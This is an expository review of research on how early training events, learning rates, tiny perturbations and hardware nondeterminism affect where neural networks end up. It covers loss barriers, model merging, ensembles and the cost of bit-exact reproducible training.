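The learning rate can have lasting effects through curvature. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the observation that sharpness often rises early in training. In their model, it rises until SGD can no longer settle along the sharpest direction. SGD is stable along that direction as long as

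(1 − ηλ)² + s²η²(N − B) / (B(N − 1)) ≤ 1

where η is the learning rate, λ the sharpness, N the number of training images and B the batch size. Here s measures how much the curvature along that direction varies between images. The break-even point is the first moment at which the left side reaches 1. With full batches the second term disappears, and the point comes when λ reaches 2/η, the threshold for overshooting. Higher learning rates and smaller batches bring it forward, to a lower sharpness. After that, the model predicts that SGD will avoid sharper regions for the rest of the run.

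In a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the highest sharpness was 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 211 with 0.01. These values are close to the full-batch thresholds of 20 and 200. Sharpness and gradient noise both peaked early, when training accuracy was near 60%.

This shows that the learning rate limits how sharp a region the network enters. It is weaker evidence that the early rate permanently fixes the curvature, because the compared runs used different rates and did not switch to a common one after the break-even point. Jastrzębski and colleagues left the connection with critical learning periods to future work.

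### Can a higher learning rate repair the damage?

Early training data can lower a network's final accuracy even when nothing is wrong with the data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a dataset and then on all of it. This approach, called a warm start, saved time, but the networks were less accurate on new images than networks trained on everything from the beginning. On CIFAR-10, a warm-started ResNet-18 reached 51.7% accuracy with SGD, compared with 56.2% without the warm start, and 74.4% with Adam, compared with 78.0%. These figures are low partly because they trained the networks without augmentation and on only two-thirds of the available data. A few epochs on the half dataset were enough to reduce accuracy.

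Warm starting hardly affected logistic regression, which has a convex loss. Ash and Adams found that some combinations of learning rate and batch size let warm-started ResNets match fresh ones, but training then took as long as starting over. The final weights of the networks that did well correlated little with the weights from the first stage, so the networks seemed to have lost what they had learned. Shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before the second stage worked better, because it closed the gap and kept some of the time saved.

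Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, reproduced the warm-start loss with constant learning rates and substantially reduced it by making the rate ten times higher in the second stage. They propose that training begins with an exploratory phase, in which noise moves the network between regions until it reaches one wide enough to hold it. A refinement phase follows. A network that has already learned to ignore irrelevant details has less noise in its gradients, so it explores less in the second stage, but a higher learning rate amplifies the noise that remains.

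In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) applied this idea to the blur experiment. He first reproduced the original damage in a ResNet-18, using the same falling learning rate. He then reset the rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the images became clear, which almost closed the accuracy gap. In a version where the network first trained on only 1,000 clear images, the reset closed the gap completely.

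The higher the learning rate was reset, the better the network recovered. Resetting it to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur made the damage worse, because the normal schedule would still have been at about 0.05 or 0.03. The earlier result with a fixed rate is consistent with this, since that rate was also 0.001. Recovery seems to depend on how high the rate is once the good data arrives, whether or not it has fallen beforehand.

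Much of the damage that Achille and colleagues considered permanent was therefore permanent only under their learning-rate schedule. Some of the blur gap remained after a restart, however, and Pawlak reports that restarts worked less well when only some classes had been blurred. In those experiments, networks often confused blurred classes with clear ones even when overall accuracy was high.

Pawlak also tested a wider range of image defects. At moderate severity, changes in brightness or colour saturation did not reduce accuracy, and fog and most kinds of blur reduced it by less than 2 percentage points. Coarse pixelation and heavy image compression reduced it more. Training first on 2% of the images did more damage than any of the defects in his severity tests.

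### Early data in language models

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (October 2026), Harwani and Zheng asked whether larger models are less vulnerable to lasting harm from early data, which they called "primacy bias". They trained small image classifiers with two hidden layers for 30,000 steps on images with random labels, then for 120,000 steps mainly on correctly labeled ones. Narrow networks ended up much less accurate than networks trained on correct labels from the start, but this difference nearly vanished in wide networks.

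Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Half the models spent the first half of training on English, while the others spent it on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model received three batches of English for each batch of the other material. At all three sizes, the models that had started with other material finished with a higher loss on English.

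This looks like a critical period, but the two groups also saw different amounts of English. English made up 87.5% of the training data for the English-first models and 37.5% for the others. For the largest model, that is about 1.2 billion bytes of English compared with 0.5 billion. Harwani and Zheng judged the second half long enough for the models to largely converge. If the models had not fully converged, some of the difference would reflect less training on English.

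The same problem affects the proposed remedy, Exposure Therapy, which replaces a random 30% of training batches with English throughout the run. This lowered the final English loss, but it also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%. A fair test of early exposure would keep the total amount of English the same and vary only its timing.

Model capacity could explain why some networks recover and others do not. In the image classifiers, Harwani and Zheng compared the neurons that responded most strongly to the early data with those that responded most strongly to the later data. The two groups generally overlapped less in wider networks. A wide network can learn new material with neurons that the early data left mostly unused, while a narrow one has to repurpose neurons that are already in use. Repurposing them requires larger weight changes, which a high learning rate makes easier.

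On this account, capacity and learning rate both help overcome the same obstacle. The account also resolves the apparent conflict between the results from the language models and those from Pawlak's restarts. The language models trained at a constant rate of 0.00015 after warm-up, so resetting the rate to its starting value would have changed nothing. A much higher rate might help, as it did in Berariu and colleagues' experiments, but Harwani and Zheng did not try one.

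Two results are hard to explain by scarce capacity. Berariu and colleagues found a clear warm-start loss even in very deep and wide ResNets, so extra capacity does not always help. Harwani and Zheng found that the gap persisted in their largest model, which they attribute to having given larger models more data, keeping capacity scarce. But the data fell from about 2.9 bytes per weight in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest, so if scarce capacity caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk. Unequal exposure to English is a simpler explanation for at least part of it.

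### Comparing the two effects

The table compares results on critical periods with results on basin sensitivity. The figures come from different networks, but most are for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| | Basin sensitivity | Critical learning period |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | a one-time weight change, or ordinary training noise | many epochs of defective data or poor settings |
| Smallest effective disturbance | a tiny change to one weight | a few epochs on part of the data |
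| Does the type of disturbance matter? | little at the start | yes; blur harms, flipping does not |
| Most sensitive time | the start of training | around epoch 30 for blur |
| Mostly over by | the first few epochs | epochs 40 to 60 for blur |
| Effect on accuracy | little or none | lower |

The difference in timing alone makes a single cause unlikely. ResNet-20 becomes stable to training noise after about five epochs, before the most harmful period of blurring begins. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos also noted that critical periods last well beyond the early phase they studied. In their experiments, training on blurred images for a while even helped produce a good starting point for pruned networks.

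A second argument comes from training on upside-down images. Many epochs of this must change the weights by far more than the tiny perturbations that send a ResNet-20 to a different basin, so the network almost certainly ends up in a different basin from one trained only on upright images. It is still just as accurate, so reaching a different basin is not enough to cause lasting damage.

Achille and colleagues rejected the idea that blur might push a network towards one bad solution, because final accuracy fell smoothly as the blur lasted longer. If the network either fell into a bad region or escaped it, accuracy should drop suddenly at some blur duration. The smooth decline is evidence against a single bad basin, but many basins of varying quality could also produce it.

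The two effects have some things in common. Both are weak or absent when the loss is convex. A convex loss rules out barriers, and logistic regression lost almost nothing from a warm start. Both effects are stronger in deeper networks, and both depend on the learning rate. Starting with a low learning rate makes networks less sensitive to small weight changes, while a high rate after the defect is removed helps them recover from bad data. Riddled basins of attraction might account for sensitivity to tiny weight changes, but they would not explain why blurring images does more harm than flipping them.

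The two-pathway network of Kleinman and colleagues shows how one early event could produce a barrier without any loss of accuracy. One copy of the network, with four layers per pathway, might share every feature equally between pathways A and B, while another learns everything in A because B was blocked early in training. Both compute the right function, but averaging their weights gives a network that reproduces each feature at only about 75% of its proper strength, so there is a barrier between them. Data defects and weight changes can evidently both affect where a network ends up, and whether accuracy also suffers depends on what the network learns from the defect.

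None of these critical-period studies measured loss barriers, and the butterfly experiments did not use defective data. Golatkar and colleagues came closest to measuring both effects in the same runs, by plotting their networks' paths through weight space, reduced to two dimensions. Networks trained without weight decay after epoch 25 or 50 finished in different regions, while those that kept it until epoch 75 or later finished near each other. This change occurs roughly when the critical period for weight decay ends. But distance in the plot doesn't show whether a barrier separates two networks, because networks that are far apart can share a basin and networks that look close in two dimensions can have a barrier between them.

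A direct test would be to train copies of one network on blurred, upside-down or clear images for N epochs, then train them all on the same clear images with the same training noise. Measuring the barriers between the copies and their accuracy for each N would show whether the two effects begin and end together. Repeating the test with a learning-rate restart would show whether damaged networks can recover within their basin or must leave it to recover.

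## Does the pattern hold for language models?

The pattern holds in part for language models. Tiny early disturbances also make copies of a language model diverge. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task, a change to the weights matters more the earlier it comes. But longer pretraining, in which the model first learns from general text, doesn't always make a language model more stable. Two 2026 studies followed disturbances through pretraining, but each introduced them at only one time.

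A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the same cross-entropy that classifiers use, with the actual next token as the correct label. A loss of 3.2 is about what a model would get by guessing evenly among 25 tokens, because e^3.2 is about 25.

### One changed row of text

In *Learned, Then Lost* (August 2026), Zachary Speck and Asa Shepard measured how much a single training example changes a finished model. Researchers usually estimate this, because measuring it takes two full training runs that differ in one example. Speck and Shepard trained 32 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. They used the version with 124 million weights, which is small enough to make full runs practical.

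Each run took 9,536 steps, with 256 rows of 1,024 tokens in each batch, which adds up to one pass through 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The 32 runs consisted of four runs for each of eight seeds. At step 200, Speck and Shepard replaced one row of the batch in three of the four. The new row always had the same text around a 194-token passage, and only the passage varied:

- a short biography of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964
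- a similar biography of Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist
- random keyboard characters

The fourth run, called the twin, kept the original row. All four runs had bit-for-bit identical weights up to the change, and training was deterministic afterwards, so the new row caused every later difference. It changed the gradient of the whole batch by only 2.2% to 2.5%.

| | Changed run and its twin | Two twins with different seeds | Ratio |
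|---|---|---|---|
| Final weight distance | 235 | 533 | 44% |
| Final loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3% |

One row of text therefore moved the final weights almost half as far as a new seed did, but produced only a small barrier. Speck and Shepard conclude that the row moved the model within its basin rather than out of it.

The changed run and its twin come close to sharing a basin, but strictly, the barrier between them is too high. It ranged from 0.115 to 0.189 in the 24 pairs, whereas two identical networks would have a barrier of exactly zero. At the worst point on the line between the copies, the loss is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 28 tokens, compared with 25 at the ends. Two runs with different seeds don't come close to sharing a basin, since the loss between them peaks near 8.1, which is equivalent to about 3,300 tokens.

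The 3% figure is also a percentage of the between-seed barrier of 4.93, which Speck and Shepard measured without first aligning the models' neurons. Models from two seeds had CKA scores between 0.88 and 0.99 in each layer, so their representations were similar overall, but neurons in matching positions had almost nothing in common. This suggests that alignment would matter. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), accounting for a transformer's symmetries can reduce or remove the barrier between two models. Alignment would therefore probably shrink the between-seed barrier and raise the 3%. It would also shorten the distance between seeds, so the 44% is a lower bound.

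The passage's content had no measurable effect on the barrier. The average barriers were 0.153 for the invented pianist, 0.146 for the real drummer and 0.145 for the random characters. Speck and Shepard had chosen in advance to compare the two biographies as their main test, which could reliably detect a difference of 0.032 or more. The random characters changed the gradient about 10% more than the biographies did, and in a somewhat different direction, but did not produce a higher barrier. The size and direction of an early perturbation also hardly mattered in the ResNet-20 experiments.

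### Learned, then forgotten

The models did learn the passages at first. Fifty steps after the change, Speck and Shepard compared models that had seen the pianist's biography with models that had seen the drummer's. Each group had a lower loss than the other group on the biography it had seen, by 0.039 for the pianist's and 0.044 for the drummer's. Both results held for all eight seeds.

By the end of training, neither advantage was detectable. For the pianist, this is good evidence of forgetting, because the original advantage was 0.039 and the final test could reliably detect one as small as 0.025. For the drummer, the test could reliably detect only an advantage of at least 0.079, so it would probably have missed the original 0.044 even if it had lasted.

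Meanwhile, the weights kept moving apart. For the pianist's biography, the average distance between a changed run and its twin was:

| Step | Distance |
|---|---|
| 199 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.4 |
| 299 | 8.7 |
| 5,049 | 220 |
| 9,535 | 237 |

The other two passages gave distances within 2% of these. The displacement was largest when the passage had left no detectable trace in the model's predictions, so most of it can't be stored information about the passage. Instead, later training amplified a small early difference. Speck and Shepard warn against using weight movement to judge how much an example influenced a model, for instance when checking whether a model has "unlearned" something.

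They describe the distance as essentially settled by the midpoint of training. They saved no weights between steps 299 and 5,049, so it may have settled much sooner. They recorded the training loss at every step, and the difference in loss between a changed run and its twin shrank for about ten steps, grew more than a hundredfold to a peak around step 300, and then slowly declined. They could not explain the initial dip.

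Step 200 is 2.1% of the way through the run, when the learning rate first reaches its peak. In ResNet-20, Kwok and colleagues found that perturbations already had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training than at the start. If GPT-2 follows a similar course, the row came after the most sensitive period. The small barrier is consistent with later disturbances leaving the basin nearly unchanged, but it can't show whether the same row at step 1 would have sent the model to a different basin.

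### A larger model trained again from the same seed

In the second study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) disturbed training from the first step. They took a model with a billion weights from DataDecide, a public collection of language models trained on different texts with several seeds, and pretrained it twice more from its original seed. Each run lasted 69,369 steps and covered 100 billion tokens.

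The two reruns used the same seed, initial weights, data order and settings as the original, and Chang and colleagues checked that the initial weights matched exactly. They made no deliberate change, so the reruns differed from each other only because of tiny variations in the processors' arithmetic. The original had also used different hardware and software.

They trained three more copies for 100 steps to see when such runs separate. After one step, nearly all the blocks of weights already differed, by about 2.5 parts in a million overall. By step 100, the difference was 1.9% between two runs on the same machine and 2.0% between runs on different machines. It had grown more than 7,000-fold, partly because the first difference was amplified and partly because every step added new rounding differences.

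At step 2,500, less than 4% of the way through the full runs, the distance between the two reruns was 85% of the distance between two models with different seeds. By the end it was 93.5%, and the distance between the first rerun and the original model was 94.4%. Switching to other hardware and software therefore added little to the separation.

Chang and colleagues also measured the cosine between the models' final weights, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.110 between the first rerun and the original, and 0.0004 between models with different seeds, so sharing a seed made the final weights only slightly more similar.

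The reruns performed as well as the originals, with final losses on unseen text of 2.649 and 2.652, compared with an average of 2.655 for the three released models trained on the same data. But they did not behave identically after the same safety training. Refusal rates on individual requests had an average correlation of 0.84 between same-seed runs, 0.81 between runs with different seeds, and 0.98 between copies of one pretrained model.

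### Does timing explain the contrast?

The two studies report different measurements, but a short calculation puts their weight distances on one scale. Suppose that all the finished models have weight vectors of equal length and that models with different seeds are at right angles. If r is the distance between two models as a share of the between-seed distance, then

cosine = 1 − r²

For the first rerun, r is 0.944, which gives a cosine of 0.109, very close to the measured 0.110. For GPT-2, r is 0.441, which gives a cosine of about 0.81.

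| | GPT-2 with one changed row | Same-seed reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | 1 billion |
| Training steps | 9,536 | 69,369 |
| Disturbance | one row of one batch | rounding differences |
| When it acts | step 200 only | every step |
| Final distance, relative to different seeds | 44% | 94% |
| Cosine of final weights | about 0.81 (calculated) | 0.11 |
| Final loss barrier | 0.148 | – |

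Timing could explain the contrast. The rounding differences began when the network was untrained, while the row was changed after 2% of training. In image classifiers, that gap would be enough for the earlier change to have a large effect on the basin and the later one a small effect.

Another possible explanation is that the rounding differences never stopped. After step 200, the GPT-2 runs received identical data and had no noise, whereas the larger model's reruns picked up new rounding differences at each of their 69,369 steps. Kwok and colleagues found that continuing noise produced higher barriers in ResNet-20 than a single perturbation of one step's size. The larger model might therefore have diverged just as far if the rounding differences had started at step 200.

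The length of the runs is a less likely cause. The reruns had covered 85% of the between-seed distance by step 2,500, while the GPT-2 runs trained for more than 9,000 steps after the change and ended at 44%. The speed of the initial separation doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the pairs separated to a similar extent at first and the contrast arose later. A hundred steps after the changed row, the GPT-2 runs were 2.5% as far apart as different seeds were at that point. The larger model's 1.9% gap after 100 steps is about 1.3% on the same scale.

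Model size could also matter, but neither study varied it while holding the disturbance fixed. Sensitivity did not decline steadily in the language model of Liu and colleagues, which is some evidence against a simple effect of timing, although they did not measure barriers.

The reruns are probably in different basins, because their weights are nearly as unrelated as those of two seeds, and in GPT-2 two seeds had a very high barrier between them. A large distance doesn't prove this, since ResNet copies can be far apart and have no barrier between them. Measuring the loss along the line between two finished reruns would settle the question and would take very little computation compared with training them.

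Separating the effect of timing from that of continuing noise would take new runs. One option is to repeat the GPT-2 experiment, replacing the row at step 1 in one run and at a different later step in each of several others. Another is to restart the larger model from checkpoints saved at different points in training and let only the rounding vary. If timing is the main cause, reruns from a late checkpoint should finish much closer together than reruns from the start.

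### Stability during fine-tuning

Most people who train language models start from a pretrained one, so what matters to them in practice is whether copies of that model stay in the same basin during fine-tuning. Neyshabur and colleagues found that copies of vision models usually do. Copies of language models seem to do so less reliably. Kwok and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Juneja and colleagues, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, for the finding that training noise alone can send fine-tuned language models to different basins.

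To measure how stable fine-tuning is, Kwok and colleagues used the same method as for ResNet-20, with one perturbation and no noise. They pretrained ResNet-50s on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned them on the other. When fine-tuning began from the end of pretraining, perturbations of up to 1% led to barriers of 0.01 or less, even when applied almost at the start of fine-tuning. When it began from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the networks were about as unstable as in ordinary training from random weights.

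The final distances in the stable cases resemble the GPT-2 result. When the researchers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and perturbed the weights near the start, the copies ended up 39.4 apart after a perturbation of 0.001% and 40.4 apart after one a thousand times larger. Training amplified even the smallest perturbation, but the barrier was 0.00 both times, so the copies stayed in one basin.

The researchers then tested MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. They took checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned each on five language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a review is positive. As in the vision experiments, earlier perturbations led to higher barriers. But more pretraining did not reliably make the model more stable. On two of the tasks, QNLI (judging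 whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (judging whether one statement follows from another), the barriers were highest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining.

The result was similar for OLMo-1B, a more recent kind of model that has a billion weights and writes text one token at a time, as chatbots do. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Earlier and larger perturbations again produced higher barriers, and so did starting from later checkpoints.

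These experiments had only two runs per setting, but they show that the timing effect extends to language models. Early changes in a fine-tuning run matter most, whether the model has had a little pretraining or a lot. In the small vision models, longer training always made the starting point more stable, but in language models the effect of longer pretraining varied between tasks.

### Why might more pretraining reduce stability?

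Kwok and colleagues speculate that the final MultiBERT checkpoint had overfitted its pretraining data, which was repeated about 100 times, and that this made it brittle in fine-tuning. They connect this with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, a 2025 paper by Springer and colleagues. As evidence, they point out that before fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was less accurate on QNLI and RTE than the earlier ones.

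That evidence is weak, as their own test results show:

| Task | Pretraining steps | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 20,000 | 54% | 84% |
| QNLI | 200,000 | 52% | 89% |
| QNLI | 2,000,000 | 44% | 91% |
| RTE | 20,000 | 53% | 64% |
| RTE | 200,000 | 53% | 64% |
| RTE | 2,000,000 | 47% | 66% |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the final checkpoint had a loss of 0.70 on each task, close to the 0.69 expected from giving both answers equal probability. None of the checkpoints could do the tasks yet, so the differences in the third column are weak evidence about overfitting. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks, even though it was less stable.

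Language may not be the deciding factor either. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned vision transformers, which apply the design behind most language models to images. Two of these had 86 million weights each and had learned from the same large image collection, but one had received further training on a smaller collection, and its barriers were about ten times higher. The amount or type of earlier training is a possible cause of this difference, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two models came from a public repository and the details of their training are not fully known.

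Weight distance also predicts the barrier less well than it did in the smaller vision models. The two rose together in ResNet-20 but showed little or no relationship in fine-tuned MultiBERT and vision transformers. OLMo was closer to ResNet-20, so this weak relationship isn't a general property of language models either. In MultiBERT, higher barriers went with less similar representations, which suggests that the copies differed in how they processed the text and not only in how their neurons were ordered.

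### Averaging weights

Whether two models share a basin has a direct practical consequence, because it determines whether their weights can be averaged. Model merging, as practitioners call it, combines several networks into one without further training. In its simplest form, the merged weights are

w = w₀ + λ [ (w₁ − w₀) + (w₂ − w₀) ]

Here w₀ is the pretrained model, w₁ and w₂ are two fine-tuned versions of it, and λ sets how much of their changes to keep. With λ = ½, the formula gives the average of w₁ and w₂, which is the midpoint of the line along which researchers measure the barrier. If the barrier is close to zero, the merged model's loss is no worse than the average of the two models' losses, but if it is high, merging can destroy what both models learned.

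Crisostomi describes several uses of model merging. Developers often fine-tune one model many times with different settings and keep the best version, but averaging the versions can give a better model than any of them. Merging can also combine the skills of different models, such as one that writes code and one that speaks Japanese. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its pretrained original can restore general abilities that fine-tuning damaged. At the time of writing, about 30% of the models on a widely used public leaderboard were made by merging.

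All of these start from one pretrained model, which fixes how the neurons are arranged before the copies separate. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) states that a straight low-loss path typically requires either shared early training or aligning the weights. Developers also average successive checkpoints of a single pretraining run, which share all training up to the earlier checkpoint. According to Crisostomi, this averaging can replace lowering the learning rate at the end of training.

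Starting from the same pretrained model helps models merge well but doesn't guarantee it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound on merging error that tightens as the models get closer together, and argues that fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to leave the pretrained model's basin. Despite this bound, distance can be a poor guide to which pairs will merge well, as the MultiBERT results show. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) is more cautious. It calls large pretrained models promising for weight averaging, partly because they have so many weights, but warns that this doesn't make every pair safe to merge.

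The length of fine-tuning also matters. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small, restricted correction to them. The barriers grew with longer fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference length, when the models had heavily overfitted. The paper concludes that the restriction keeps the models in the pretrained basin and that merging remains workable. But a barrier approaching 0.35 would fail the strict test for a shared basin. It is more than twice the barrier that one changed row produced in GPT-2, although losses on different tasks are not directly comparable. The paper also subtracts the two models' average loss when calculating the barrier, which can overstate it when their losses differ.

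### Combining predictions

An ensemble keeps the networks separate and combines their predictions. It needs no low-loss path between them, so it works for networks in different basins, but every network has to run on every input. It benefits from networks that make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they always make the same mistakes, a majority vote is also right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

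0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

An early disturbance that would ruin a merge can still be useful for an ensemble, which can benefit from differences between its networks. Kwok and colleagues suggest deliberately perturbing networks during fine-tuning, where copies of one pretrained model might otherwise be too alike. In their ResNet-20 experiments, pairs with less similar representations made slightly better ensembles. But the trend did not appear in a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and they leave open which perturbations, if any, would reliably help.

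Networks may not need to be in different basins to be diverse. Kwok and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which fine-tuned networks that reached different basins were more diverse and made better ensembles. But they also cite *How Good Is a Single Basin?* (2024), by Lion and colleagues, as evidence that one basin can contain equally diverse networks. This is plausible because networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual examples.

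When to separate several versions of a language model therefore depends on how they will be used. Versions meant for merging should share as much training as possible and then have short, gentle fine-tuning. The barrier between them should be checked before averaging, because a long pretraining run alone doesn't guarantee a low barrier. Versions meant for an ensemble can separate earlier, even at the first step, but each then needs its own pretraining run. The same-seed reruns show that these runs can produce very different weights even if they share a seed.

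## Can a training run be repeated, and how different are the results if it cannot?

Engineers can repeat a training run bit for bit, but only if they fix the order of every addition as well as the seed. Otherwise, a rerun tends to disagree with the original on about as many inputs as a run with a new seed would. Average accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changes, so whether the difference matters depends on what the model is for.

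### Why the same seed can give different weights

Computers do most of the arithmetic of training in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of the rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with three numbers in the common 32-bit format:

(100,000,000 + 0.000001) − 100,000,000 = 0

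(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 0.000001 = 0.000001

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding a millionth changes nothing. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the millionth is added, so it remains in the result.

Each training step adds up long lists of such numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) splits the work among hundreds of small processors, and in the fastest method each one adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes. The finishing order varies from run to run, so the rounding does too. Qiang and colleagues ran the same gradient calculation ten times for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. The largest difference in any gradient value averaged 0.00024 for one type of attention and 0.00049 for another. A seed can't prevent this because it controls the program's random numbers, not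 the hardware's timing.

Repeating a run on another type of machine adds more differences. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, point out that software chooses different matrix-multiplication routines for different GPUs, which add numbers in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe several other causes. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also produce different random numbers from the same seed. With conventional software, changing the number of GPUs also changes the order of the training data.

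### What an exact repeat requires and costs

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. A reproducible one, in their sense, also gives the same bits on different hardware.

To make training deterministic, engineers have to stop the order in which processors finish from affecting the sums. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese language models, describes one way. Each small processor writes to its own area of memory, and a second step adds the contents of those areas in a fixed order. Another approach makes the order irrelevant by rounding only once, at the end. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), a running total 2,098 bits wide makes this possible because it can hold any sum of 64-bit numbers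 exactly.

Reproducing a run on different hardware requires much more. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. On every chip, their software adds numbers in one fixed order, rounds each product before adding to it, and treats the smallest numbers as zero because Apple's GPUs do. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The training data form a single fixed stream, so the batches stay the same however many GPUs share the work.

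The table gives published costs for different kinds of guarantee.

| Guarantee | What the researchers measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same bits on one machine | NVIDIA's cuDNN library in 2021 | about 15% slower |
| Same bits on one machine | gradient calculation for attention, 2026 | up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| Same bits whatever else is in the batch | matrix multiplication | about 20% lower throughput |
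| Same bits on different hardware | Open-1B's whole training system on 48 GPUs | 5.2 times slower |

The 37.9% figure covers only one part of training. Qiang and colleagues expect determinism to slow the other parts only slightly. They recovered some of the lost speed by rescheduling the work, which made the attention calculation up to 1.28 times faster and a whole transformer block about 5% faster. *DeepSeek-V4* reports deterministic training with "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall figure. Exact repetition on one type of machine is therefore practical even for very large models.

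Repeating a run across different hardware is still slow, and the factor of 5.2 understates the slowdown. That figure compares Open-1B, which used 8-bit arithmetic for much of its work, with an ordinary 16-bit version in PyTorch, a widely used training library. When both versions use 16 bits, the published speeds imply a factor of 8.8. The comparison also used a slow network between machines, which held back the ordinary version more. On a single machine with eight GPUs, the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower than the ordinary one.

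Turning on a "deterministic mode" may not be enough to make a run repeatable. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) tested an already trained model and found that reruns still differed in PyTorch's deterministic mode. The cause was one attention routine in cuDNN, and disabling it made every output match without slowing the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also studied trained models, and got bit-identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs all stayed the same.

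Making a run exactly repeatable does not make training less sensitive to small changes. If an engineer adds one training example, changes the learning rate slightly or moves a deterministic run to another type of GPU without software like Gensyn's, the new run can diverge from the original as far as it would have without deterministic training. More precise arithmetic is unlikely to help much, especially if basins of attraction are riddled, as Ly and Gong propose. A deterministic run still gives only one of the many results that the same recipe could have produced.

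### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between runs. They trained ResNet-14, a small image classifier, to about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over 500 epochs. For each source, they trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the others fixed. In another 100 runs, they fixed every source and changed only one randomly chosen weight in the first layer, by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. In one case, a weight of −0.0066514308 became −0.0066514313.

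The spread in the table is the standard deviation of test accuracy across the 100 runs.

| What varied | Accuracy spread (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

With all four sources switched on, the spread was 0.26 points, hardly more than for any one alone. If the sources contributed separately, their variances would add, and the spread would be about 0.47 points. Summers and Dinneen conclude that the sources all trigger the same instability, and that any change to the weights, however small, can trigger it.

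In one pair of networks, a one-bit change had shifted accuracy by 0.18 points after the first epoch. The gap grew to 2.33 points after the second epoch and 10.42 after the third, when one network was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By the end of training both were at about 90%, but other pairs trained in the same way still gave different predictions for about one image in ten.

The result does not hold equally for every network. Summers and Dinneen compared the churn from a one-bit change with the churn from all sources together:

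| Network and data | One bit | All sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One convolutional hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small recurrent language model, news text | 17.7% | 17.4% |

Linear models have a convex loss, which has no ridges that could push two nearby runs apart. After a one-bit change, they followed almost exactly the same path through training and ended with identical predictions. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to create the instability. The instability was weaker on MNIST, where Frankle and colleagues also found that a small network was stable from the first step.

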